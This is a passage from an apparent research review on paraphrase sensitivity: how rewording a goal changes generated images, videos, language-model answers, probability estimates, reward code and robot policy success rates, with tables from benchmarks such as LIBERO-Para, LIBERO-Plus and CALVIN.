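| As written | Untrained | 47.69 | 44.47 | 4.92 | 11.14% |
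| As written | VARI | 52.13 | 49.53 | 2.76 | 4.43% |
| Rewritten | Untrained | 57.63 | 53.09 | 6.91 | 7.64% |
| Rewritten | VARI | 59.91 | 56.28 | 4.57 | 4.14% |

For the untrained model, rewriting raised the scores by more than VARI training did. The worst wording with the rewriter scored 53.09, higher than the best wording without it, at about 49.4. However, the gap between wordings grew from 4.92 to 6.91 points, probably because the rewriter handles each wording separately and adds different details to each. Leaving the rewriter on probably gives the best chance of a correct video, but it can't be relied on to make "mug" and "cup" equivalent.

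The benefits of rewriting are also uneven. *Anchored Video Generation* (Hassan, Van Delft and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four open video models. On T2V-CompBench, rewriting raised the score for the number of objects in all four, but lowered the score for attributes that change during the video, such as a leaf turning from green to red. On VBench 2.0, the score for changing attributes rose in all three models tested, while the score for changes in object position fell in two of them. Whether rewriting helps with motion therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the benchmark measures it.

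For a robot, the main concern is that a rewriter adds content the person never requested and may never see. *RAPO++* (2025) instructs its rewriter to "conceive some additional actions to make the sentence more dynamic". That may suit a short film, but a robot following a video plan will try to perform the added actions. In a household where "cup" means the mug, a rewriter given only the sentence could also expand "place the cup on the shelf" into a description of a clear drinking glass. The generator would then receive an unambiguous request for the wrong object.

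Some developers try to keep the rewriter faithful to the original prompt. *VPO* (2025) identifies unintended changes of meaning as a weakness of existing rewriters and trains one to stay accurate. In human evaluation with the video model CogVideoX, it improved the win rate by 14% over the official rewriter, which suggests that a rewriter can stay accurate without reducing quality. *SCMAPR* (2026) splits the original prompt into separate requirements, labels each one as present, missing or contradicted in the rewritten text, and repairs the text, giving priority to the original.

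A system that rewrites the prompt repeatedly until the video looks good may also drop part of what the user wanted, since asking for less may be the easiest way to remove a visible flaw. *VQQA* (2026) forbids its rewriter from replacing a fast-moving car with a parked one just because the motion is hard to generate. In *Retrieval, Refinement, and Ranking for Text-to-Video Generation via Prompt Optimization* (2026), a model compares the video with both the user's short prompt and the expanded one, and treats the user's prompt as the ground truth. This matters because a video could match the expanded prompt perfectly and still show the wrong goal.

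Better prompts have a limited effect when the video model can't carry out what they describe. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave video models a photograph and a task, such as driving a toy car through a maze. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video obeys the rules, so a car that reaches the exit through a wall loses points. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100. For seven of the tasks, the researchers then tested HunyuanVideo-1.5, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7 with prompts that contained the whole solution, including the list of turns in the maze. This helped some models, but the gains were limited, especially for HunyuanVideo-1.5. These prompts add information, so they aren't paraphrases, but they suggest how little even an ideal rewriter might achieve on difficult tasks.

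As with images, video models rarely recover from a bad start. The researchers decoded unfinished videos from four open models at several points during denoising. Between any two checkpoints, fewer than 1% of the videos went from a wrong solution to a correct one. Between steps 10 and 20, about a quarter switched from one wrong solution to another.

### Fixing the first frame

Hassan and colleagues argue that many apparent failures of motion begin with a badly composed scene. For example, a model that renders "a chicken tasting the sauce" as a roast chicken can't animate the request correctly. To prevent this, they give the video model an anchor image to use as the first frame. A language model describes how the scene should look at the start, an image generator draws it, and the video model animates the drawing according to the original prompt.

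The description of the starting scene was essential. With the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 model, the average VBench 2.0 score was 54.9% without an anchor image and 63.3% with one generated from that description. Generating the image from the original video prompt instead gave a score of only 55.8%, because the image often showed the middle of the action. Rewriting helps here by separating the starting state from the events that follow.

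Fixing the anchor also removes much of the variation between videos. Hassan and colleagues made 25 videos per prompt in each of several conditions and measured their diversity, mostly in appearance.

| What changed between the 25 videos | Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters | Wan 2.2, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with one fixed anchor image | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Seed, with no anchor | 0.58 | 0.53 |
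| Wording, with no anchor | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Rewording changed the videos more than a new seed did, but this is weak evidence of paraphrase sensitivity. The researchers asked a language model for variations to increase diversity and do not report checking that these kept the original meaning, so some of the difference may come from changes in meaning.

Replacing one anchor with another made little difference to correctness. Five anchors drawn from the same description gave T2V-CompBench scores with an average standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.097 for different seeds without an anchor. The gap comes almost entirely from three of the seven categories: spatial relations, interactions, and which character performs which action. In the other four, seeds produced only about 1.4 times as much variation as anchors. But those three matter for a robot, because they include whether the hand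 picks up the mug or the glass.

A robot's current camera frame can serve as the anchor, since it shows the real mug, glass and shelf. Starting the video from that frame should prevent a rewording from changing the scene, but the wording can still affect which object the hand reaches for and where it ends up. Hassan and colleagues kept the anchor fixed and varied the seed, not the wording, so their results don't show how much of the wording's effect would remain.

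The closest evidence comes from video editing. *Versatile Editing of Video Content, Actions, and Dynamics without Training* (2026) tried five phrasings of the same edit in each of two scenarios and found that the results looked similar. Two scenarios are too few to estimate how often a phrasing fails, and editing starts from a complete video, which constrains the result more than a single photograph does. A tester can run the same comparison from a single robot camera frame by keeping the frame and seeds fixed, changing only the wording, and checking both which object the hand touches and what the last frame shows.

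## How rewording changes what language models specify

A language model can supply a goal without generating an image. In the kitchen, a robot's software might ask a model which object the person wants on the shelf and act on the answer. It might ask how probable each outcome should be and use the numbers as a target distribution. It might also ask the model to write a success criterion, or a reward function in code. Replacing "mug" with "cup" could change the answer, the probabilities or the code. Most of the evidence concerns answers, and much of it comes from old or small models.

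### Answers and judgements

Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), the usual references for large effects of wording, reported that changing a prompt's format or phrasing could substantially change a model's benchmark score. In an extreme example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

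Hua and colleagues argue that the scoring causes much of the measured prompt sensitivity. Suppose the right answer is "the mug" and a model replies "the one with the handle". A program that checks for the exact words will mark the reply wrong, although a person would accept it. For multiple-choice questions, a common method ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. If a new prompt changes how the model phrases its replies, either method can record a change in accuracy even when the model's answer is the same.

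To test this, they used seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. They scored the replies in the usual way and also had a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with the usual scoring to 0.005 with the language model's judgments. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave equally stable rankings on a mathematics benchmark where the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, which supports the explanation.

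Some of the sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, and for the rest, correctness depended on the template.

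Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable for a benchmark. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing a question's usual result, about 27% of questions would have mixed results across 12 templates, while the average score would barely change. But a stable average doesn't help a person who sets a single goal if their question is among the 27%.

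The templates also reworded only the instructions around each question, whereas a goal description corresponds to the question itself. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reworded the questions and left the answer options unchanged. Two models of about 7 billion parameters paraphrased questions for each other to answer. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some answers changed from wrong to right.

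Part of that drop may not come from sensitivity to wording. The automatic checks tested whether the text had changed and was long enough, but not whether it kept the same meaning, and Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or omitted information. The models may also have memorised some of the original questions during training, which would inflate the score for the original wording but is unlikely to matter for a request about someone's own kitchen.

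Opinion questions are closer to questions about what a person wants, since a model can't look up the answer to either. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of the answers matched the most common answer to the same question. With five paraphrases per question, this means that between a sixth and a half of the questions received at least one answer that differed from the most common one.

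Raw agreement can also mislead. If a model outputs "Yes" nine times in ten, whatever the question, two of its answers will match 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The three most consistent models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored only 0.31.

Some of the answers may have changed for good reason. One question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who supports generous grants but not free tuition could answer no to the first and yes to the second. Only one person checked the paraphrases, so it is hard to say how many of the changed answers were mistakes.

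*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models in this debate. Its prompts describe scenes in which a robot must choose which of two things to deal with first, for example a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in. One model paraphrased the 285 prompts and two others checked the results, which left 262. Li, Chen and colleagues then compared how often four models chose the person or animal under each wording, with four samples per prompt.

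| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 12% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17% | 19% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 16% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 79% | 73% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable. The data rule out a large shift in the overall rate for the three chat models, but not a fall of 22 points for Jev, a model that returns a structured choice instead of text.

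This result conflicts less than it seems to with Alhetelah and Ahmad's opinion study, which counts individual answers that change. The table above shows only overall rates, in which opposite changes cancel out.

Chance also complicates the comparison. Under the original wording alone, the three chat models in the table each made both choices across their four samples in 35% to 38% of the scenes. More reasoning reduced this variation in most of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same choice every time in 65% of the scenes with reasoning switched off and in 89% at the low setting. The paraphrase test used only the lowest reasoning settings, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also reduces the effect of wording.

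Adding a new consideration had a much larger effect than paraphrasing did. In another experiment, with four other models, the researchers inserted a sentence that put living beings before property into the model's written reasoning. This raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points, compared with inserting a neutral sentence of the same length. The result suggests that a few extra words can change a model's choices more than a thorough rewording if they introduce a new priority. Adding "and mind the glass" to "Put the mug on the shelf" might have this effect.

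### Do people vary as well?

If rewording instructions also changes people's answers, a model whose answers change may be reflecting a real difference in how people understand the words. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* with two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They wrote ten versions of the instructions for each task and gave them to paid annotators and to five open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instruction, while each model answered 100 times.

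The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers under each version with those under the original. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. Small samples inflate the human figure, because two groups of ten people will differ quite a lot even if they read the same instructions, so the gap doesn't establish that people are more sensitive.

People and models are better compared by how much their divergence varies with the type of change. Its standard deviation across versions was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models. When the instructions for rating offensiveness listed the labels in reverse order, divergence ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 across models, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 when only a conjunction changed. For people, it was 0.32 with the labels reversed and 0.31 with the conjunction changed.

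People's answers also differed significantly from those under the original instructions in eight of 18 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. Most of the changes that affected people altered the available labels, added definitions or asked for something extra, such as a confidence score. Changing a conjunction had no detectable effect in either task. Asking annotators to be careful affected people's emotion labels but hardly affected the models.

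Comparing how people and a model respond to a reworded goal can separate the model's errors from real differences in meaning. If people in the household respond alike to "mug" and "cup" and the model doesn't, the difference is the model's error.

### Probabilities over outcomes

A system can get a target distribution from a language model by repeatedly asking for a single outcome and counting the answers, or by asking once for all the probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that the first method fails badly. They studied "silicon sampling", the use of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, but the same problem would affect an agent's target distribution.

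They began by giving GPT-4o an explicit distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asking for one draw from it. The model answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for 50% on the first of five options and 50% on the last, it always chose the first. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also returned some numbers more often than others.

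Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, doesn't solve this. If the model's internal scores for A and B differ by a gap g, then at temperature T the odds of A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(g / T)

For odds of 70 to 30, the gap g divided by the temperature T must equal ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. For some targets the gap was about 14 or more, which would require a temperature of at least about 17, but the API allows at most 2.

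The cause appears to be the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Total variation distance measures how much probability would have to move for a model's answers to match the requested distribution. For the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.54 after this training. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, it rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code and other material, but not on instructions, did no worse than the original.

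Asking for all the probabilities at once worked far better, with an average distance of 0.03 compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for single draws. This was a weak test of knowledge, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from real opinion surveys.

In the sampling method, the model answered each question as 100 imaginary respondents who differed in age, sex, race, education, income and party. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. The table shows the average distance between each method's results and the survey data.

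| Method | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| One answer per imaginary respondent | 0.46 |
| The same, with respondents matched to the real ones | 0.48 |
| One answer per imaginary respondent, with varied prompts | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution | 0.22 |

Describing the distribution was more accurate than sampling even for the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst (a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49). It also did better on three open models with a different set of questions.

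A distance of 0.22 is large for an agent's target, since a shift of 5.5 percentage points was enough to make the two kitchen policies tie, though it may be good enough for a rough picture of public opinion. The distance is also a poor measure of accuracy on rare outcomes, where small errors have the largest effect on the agent's reward.

The study offers only limited evidence on whether rewording changes the distribution a model describes. Another published prompt that also asks for probabilities gave about the same average accuracy, but the two prompts may still have produced different probabilities for the same question.

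For applications that need a separate answer from each imaginary respondent, Jang and colleagues varied the prompt from one call to the next. They changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description, which gave 36 combinations. This reduced the distance between the answers and the survey data by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no additional calls. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had little or no effect.

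If a model gives a fixed answer to each wording, the spread of its answers depends on which wordings are used, so it isn't a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers "mug" to two descriptions of the kitchen task and "glass" to a third. Using the three equally often gives 67% for the mug and 33% for the glass. If a near copy of the third description, which also gets "glass", replaces one of the other two, the figures become 33% and 67%, even though the model still gives the same answer to each description and the person's wish hasn't changed.

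A lower distance from the survey data doesn't prove otherwise, because almost any mix of answers is closer to the data than one answer repeated every time. If the true distribution is 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that always gives the first answer has a distance of 0.50. Choosing among the three answers at random would reduce this to 0.17 without using any knowledge of the question.

The KAIST researchers recognised this problem and found signs that the added variation was more than noise. With varied prompts, the difference between imaginary Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.68 with the real difference, up from 0.57. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution that the same model described when asked, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. Jang and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but a new wording may change the answer more easily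 when the model is already close to undecided.

The spread across wordings is therefore a rough warning that the choice may be close. It isn't a measured probability, and an agent shouldn't use it as a target without checking it against something else. The 21% figure combines three kinds of change, only one of which is a paraphrase. In open-ended tasks, where there are no options to reorder, paraphrasing alone made the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters much more varied. That experiment measured variety, so it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

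### Written goals and reward code

When a language model writes a reward function, the task description affects the agent through the code the model writes. In *CRAFT* (2025), a system for training teams of robots, the model receives descriptions of the environment and the task, along with an example reward function. It then writes a new function with separate parts, such as one reward for lifting a pot and another for keeping it level. *MLREF* (2026) similarly prompts the model for a reward that will help an agent learn "the task described in text".

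The two kitchen sentences could easily produce different functions. A model might turn "put the mug on the shelf" into code that returns 1 when the object labelled "mug" is on the shelf, and "place the cup on the shelf" into code that returns 1 when any drinking vessel is there. With the success rates from the earlier example, the mug policy averages 0.80 under both functions. The nearest-vessel policy averages 0.45 under the first and 0.95 under the second, where shelving the glass also counts, so the robot would choose a different policy for each sentence.

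Basic software tests wouldn't find the problem. The system described in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that the code runs and that its output has the right shape and type, and both kitchen functions would pass. It also deliberately requests several different reward functions from one description, so two functions can differ even when the wording is identical, as images from different seeds do.

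Experiments that reword the task and compare the resulting reward code are hard to find. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that language models will largely replace hand-written rewards, but they list the sensitivity of generated rewards to paraphrasing as an open research question. They also warn that the same model may write substantially different rewards from the same specification when the surrounding prompt changes.

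The closest evidence comes from a simpler task with a strict output format. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to return the category in JSON, a standard data format, along with short phrases copied exactly from the text. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote one set of instructions and three paraphrases of it, and ran each version three times. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of outputs that met every requirement.

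| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Mistral's rate of valid outputs was stable across all four versions, while one paraphrase cut Qwen2.5's from 50% to about 1%. The category usually stayed the same. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the original and the paraphrase often produced the same category more than 90% of the time, even when the outputs no longer followed the format. Wording therefore affected whether these models followed the format much more than which category they produced.

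The size of the drop may differ in current systems. The models are small, and the researchers limited each reply to 150 tokens, so if a paraphrase led a model to begin with an explanation, the reply could have ended before the JSON was complete. Stable categories are also weak evidence that a reward function would keep its meaning, because sorting a news item into one of four categories is much easier than writing a reward function, which involves many separate choices about objects, conditions and weights.

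For a robot, broken output is usually less dangerous than a valid function that rewards the wrong object. A program can detect invalid JSON or code that doesn't run, reject it and query the model again. Those checks don't catch a function that runs but rewards the wrong object, and Maiti and Chowdhury did not test for errors of that kind.

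## When rewording changes what the agent does

A rewording that changes a generated goal does harm only if the agent then behaves differently, and few experiments test whether it does. Some experiments give robots different goal images without rewording anything. Many others reword instructions for robots that don't use a generated goal. Nearly all of them use simulated robots.

### Which errors in a goal image matter

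*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) tested how goal images affect a robot's behaviour. The researchers gave images from nine generators to two trained policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, without further training. They ran the tests in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out up to five tasks in a row. They never reworded an instruction, so the results show which image errors harm the robot's performance but not how often rewording causes those errors. The table gives some of the success rates for GR-MG.

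| Goal given to GR-MG, along with the instruction | One task | Five tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture of the finished task | 73.6% | not tested |
| SGE-Goal picture | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image picture | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 picture | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| SuSIE picture | 55.8% | 1.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext picture | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| No picture | 59.0% | 0.2% |

SGE-Goal, the researchers' own method, trains an open image editor (here FLUX.1 Kontext) to mark where the object is and where it should end up before drawing the result. Its training data included CALVIN scenes, while Gemini had no special training for the test, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

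An automatic evaluator scored the pictures on 15 features. Across the nine generators, success closely tracked whether the picture showed the right object being moved (rank correlations of 0.92 for GR-MG and 0.95 for GHIL-Glue) and whether it showed the object in the right final place (0.90 and 0.88). The correlations with photorealism were only 0.25 and 0.07. These figures compare only nine generators, not individual pictures, but they suggest that drawing the glass, rather than the mug, on the shelf is a much more serious error than changing the lighting.

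A bad goal image can mislead a policy even when the policy also reads the original instruction. GR-MG completed 59.0% of single tasks with text alone, but only 50.3% when it was also given a goal image from the ordinary version of FLUX.1 Kontext.

Errors also add up over a sequence of tasks. If each task succeeded independently at the one-task rate, SGE-Goal would complete five in a row about 21% of the time and Gemini about 10%. SGE-Goal did better than this and Gemini did worse. The likely reason is that each generated picture is the starting point for the next edit, so an unwanted change can carry over into later goals.

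The ranking of generators depends on the test. GHIL-Glue never completed five tasks in a row with any generator. On SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict how real robots perform, Gemini came first with success in 12.5% of 96 attempts, ahead of SGE-Goal's 10.4%, a difference of only two successes. Success there still correlated strongly with showing the right object, at 0.85, while its correlation with photorealism was 0.02.

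### Rewards from reworded descriptions

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, an early study, tested how the wording used to score agents affects their behaviour. It trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone, using CLIP to decide when they had succeeded, and compared four templates: "Open [TASK]", "Open the [TASK] app", "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". The more specific descriptions produced agents that were better at opening the right app. The researchers suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows and seldom give commands such as "open".

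The way the study turns CLIP's similarities into a reward can magnify a small change. It compares the screen with the goal and with a set of other possible goals. If s₀ is the similarity between the screen and the goal, and s_j is its similarity to goal j, the estimated probability of success is

p = exp(s₀/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_j/τ)

where τ is a temperature and the sum includes the goal itself. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.8 and there is only one other goal. If the screen is 0.02 more similar to the right goal than to the other one, p is 0.88 and the agent gets the reward. If another template narrows the difference to 0.01, p falls to 0.73 and the reward disappears.

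A template can also cause the opposite error by scoring the wrong app too highly. An attempt ends as soon as the agent receives a reward, so the agent learns to stop at that app. A template that raises every similarity by the same amount has no effect, because the change cancels out.

These results date from 2023. The templates are also not strict paraphrases, since one names the operating system and two describe a screen instead of giving a command. In the more recent ReWiND study, rewording an instruction hardly changed a learned robot reward, but this result is about the reward's output, not the behaviour of agents trained on it.

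### Robots that read the instruction directly

Most experiments on wording and behaviour use vision-language-action models, which turn an instruction directly into actions. These experiments show how much a change of wording can affect a robot, but they can't show what happens to a generated goal.

LIBERO-Para, the set of 4,092 paraphrases by Kim and colleagues, is based on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten simulated tasks. All ten start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. Each policy trained on one sentence per task. The table shows its success rate with that sentence and with the paraphrases.

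| Policy | Original | Paraphrases | Drop in points | Failures on a different path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 92.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 95.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 86.3% |
| π0.5, with only the action network trained | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 79.5% |
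| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 92.2% |

Renaming the object reduced success the most. Success was 20 to 51 percentage points lower when a paraphrase used a new name, such as "range" for "stove", than when it kept the old one. Indirect requests also reduced success. On average, the policies succeeded 82.7% of the time when the action was worded as in the original, but only about 48% when the request was a question or a hint.

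Kim and colleagues suggest that reworded objects are harder for these policies than reworded actions because a stove allows few actions besides turning it on, but an instruction could call it by many names. The training data usually gives each object one name. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't help, since each task still came with a single sentence. Replacing an object's name with a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug", is therefore the type of rewording most likely to make these policies fail.

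The last column of the table estimates how many failures came from misunderstanding the task rather than from carrying it out badly. For each task, the researchers averaged the paths of the robot's hand in successful attempts, then measured how far each failed attempt strayed from that average, after allowing for differences in speed. If it strayed further than any success had, they counted it as a failure to identify the task. By this measure, 80% to 96% of the failures began with the wrong plan. However, an arm that freezes or wanders can also end up far from the usual path, so some of these robots may not have been attempting a different task.

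The study of robot policies by Li, Tan and colleagues supports the conclusion about object names. Its paraphrases kept every object's name and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal by 10.4 points, compared with about 33 for LIBERO-Para. But keeping the names didn't prevent large drops for weaker policies. The original OpenVLA lost 48.0 points on another suite when the sentence structure changed, 28.8 when the instruction had typing errors or unusual capitals, and 14.8 when only individual words changed.

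### Robots that ignore the instruction

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on all four LIBERO suites with seven types of change, including new camera angles, different lighting and rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and they concluded that the policies were largely insensitive to language. The apparent disagreement with Kim and colleagues is partly a matter of emphasis, since 25.3 points is within the range that Kim and colleagues found. But some policies did lose much less, such as OpenVLA-OFT, whose success fell by only 15.6 points.

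Two further experiments suggested that this was because the robots had learned to recognise the task from the scene and did not need the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, a suite in which the robot picks up a named object. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

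Li and colleagues gave the robot the instruction for another task, and this wrong-instruction test shows where rewording changes what the agent does. For each policy, the table gives the effect of a paraphrase and the upper limit on the share of success that depends on the right instruction.

| Policy and suite | Success that needs the right instruction | Effect of a paraphrase, in points |
|---|---|---|
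| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 67% | +1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 2% | no clear effect |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was only 1.6 points lower with the wrong instruction than with the right one, so a paraphrase that is no more confusing than a wrong instruction could lower it by at most that much. On LIBERO-Goal, none of the three policies ever succeeded with the wrong instruction, and all three did worse with paraphrases than with the original instructions. LIBERO-Plus averages suites of both kinds together, which hides the difference.

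A policy can depend on the instruction and still tolerate paraphrases. On LIBERO-Object, up to two thirds of π0.5's success depended on the instruction, but paraphrasing it didn't lower the success rate. On LIBERO-Goal, paraphrasing eliminated only 7% of π0.5's language-dependent success, compared with 48% of OpenVLA's. OpenVLA lost 46% on LIBERO-Spatial.

Other benchmarks fit this explanation. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six policies on both sets of reworded instructions. The average success rate was 84.3% on those from LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on those from LIBERO-Para, which uses only LIBERO-Goal. The two tests also ranked the policies differently, so a single "language robustness" score depends heavily on the test used. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases, instructions for other tasks, random words and missing instructions. Policies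 of a type called ACT were largely unaffected by these changes, which is a bad sign because a robot should act differently when given an instruction for another task.

### Extra words that change nothing

Irrelevant text can disrupt even a policy that follows instructions. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* after users noticed a flaw in LIBERO-Plus. The benchmark adds technical settings to 84.7% of its instructions, so an instruction to put the alphabet soup in the basket might also include "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381".

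Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small robot policy, by 18 to 52 points, depending on the version and suite. The other eight policies' success rates changed by at most 8.2 points. Most of the affected instructions belong to tests of other changes, such as camera angle, so for a policy like SmolVLA those tests partly measure how it reacts to the text.

Ordinary words had a similar effect. On LIBERO-Object, adding two neutral words to the standard instruction lowered the success rate of one SmolVLA version by 76.0 points and the other by 31.8. With 32 extra words, both almost always failed. π0.5's success rate fell by 16.4 points at that length, and those of the other five policies in this test changed by no more than 5.8 points at any length.

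The SmolVLA policies did respond to the instruction. When Ide and colleagues replaced it with the instruction for another LIBERO-Goal task, every policy did the newly requested task at least 75.8% of the time and never did the original one. But adding two neutral words after the correct instruction lowered the success of the SmolVLA versions by 61.6 and 51.2 points on the same suite. A policy can therefore pass a wrong-instruction test and still fail more often when the wording changes harmlessly.

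Settings unrelated to language also affect how well a robot performs. Robot policies usually predict several actions at a time, and Ide and colleagues varied how many the robot carried out before looking at the scene again. Using ten instead of the default number raised the success rates of five out of six policies by 3 to 24 points, so a fair comparison of two wordings keeps this number fixed.

### Where the meaning gets lost

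A robot that fails after an instruction is reworded may have misunderstood the new wording, or understood it but failed to act on it. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that much of the problem is in acting on the instruction.

One experiment compared the actions a policy chose for each paraphrase with those it chose in the same situation for the original wording of all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The closest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% for guessing. The policies had therefore kept some information about the task, though the actions of VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA were often closer to those for a wrong task.

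Yin and Zhang then examined VLA-Adapter, in which a language model processes the instruction and a separate network chooses the actions. While the robot was following a paraphrase, they replaced the language model's output just before the last stage of the action network with the output for the original wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the paraphrase lowers success by changing the language model's output. Yin and Zhang also take it as proof that the model still represented the right task when given the paraphrase, but it falls short of proof because the replacement itself supplied the right task.

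A second experiment gives better support. The researchers used eight of the tasks to identify 32 patterns that distinguished the model's output for paraphrases from its output for the original wording. They then removed these patterns while the robot worked on the other two tasks, without giving it anything from the original instructions. This roughly halved the difference between the robot's actions under the two wordings, while removing random patterns had no effect. The success rate rose from 55% to 90%, but in only 20 attempts.

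One remedy, semantic re-binding, gives the action network a separate encoding of the instruction from T5, an older language model that does not see the camera image. VLA-Adapter's own language model receives only the fixed sentence "perform the task", and the action network is trained from scratch. The method raised VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% without any paraphrases in the training data. When VLA-Adapter's language model still received the original instruction, adding T5 raised success to only 47.3%. A version of the method raised SmolVLA's success from 4.5% to 49.1%, but π0.5, which was already fairly robust, gained only two percentage points.

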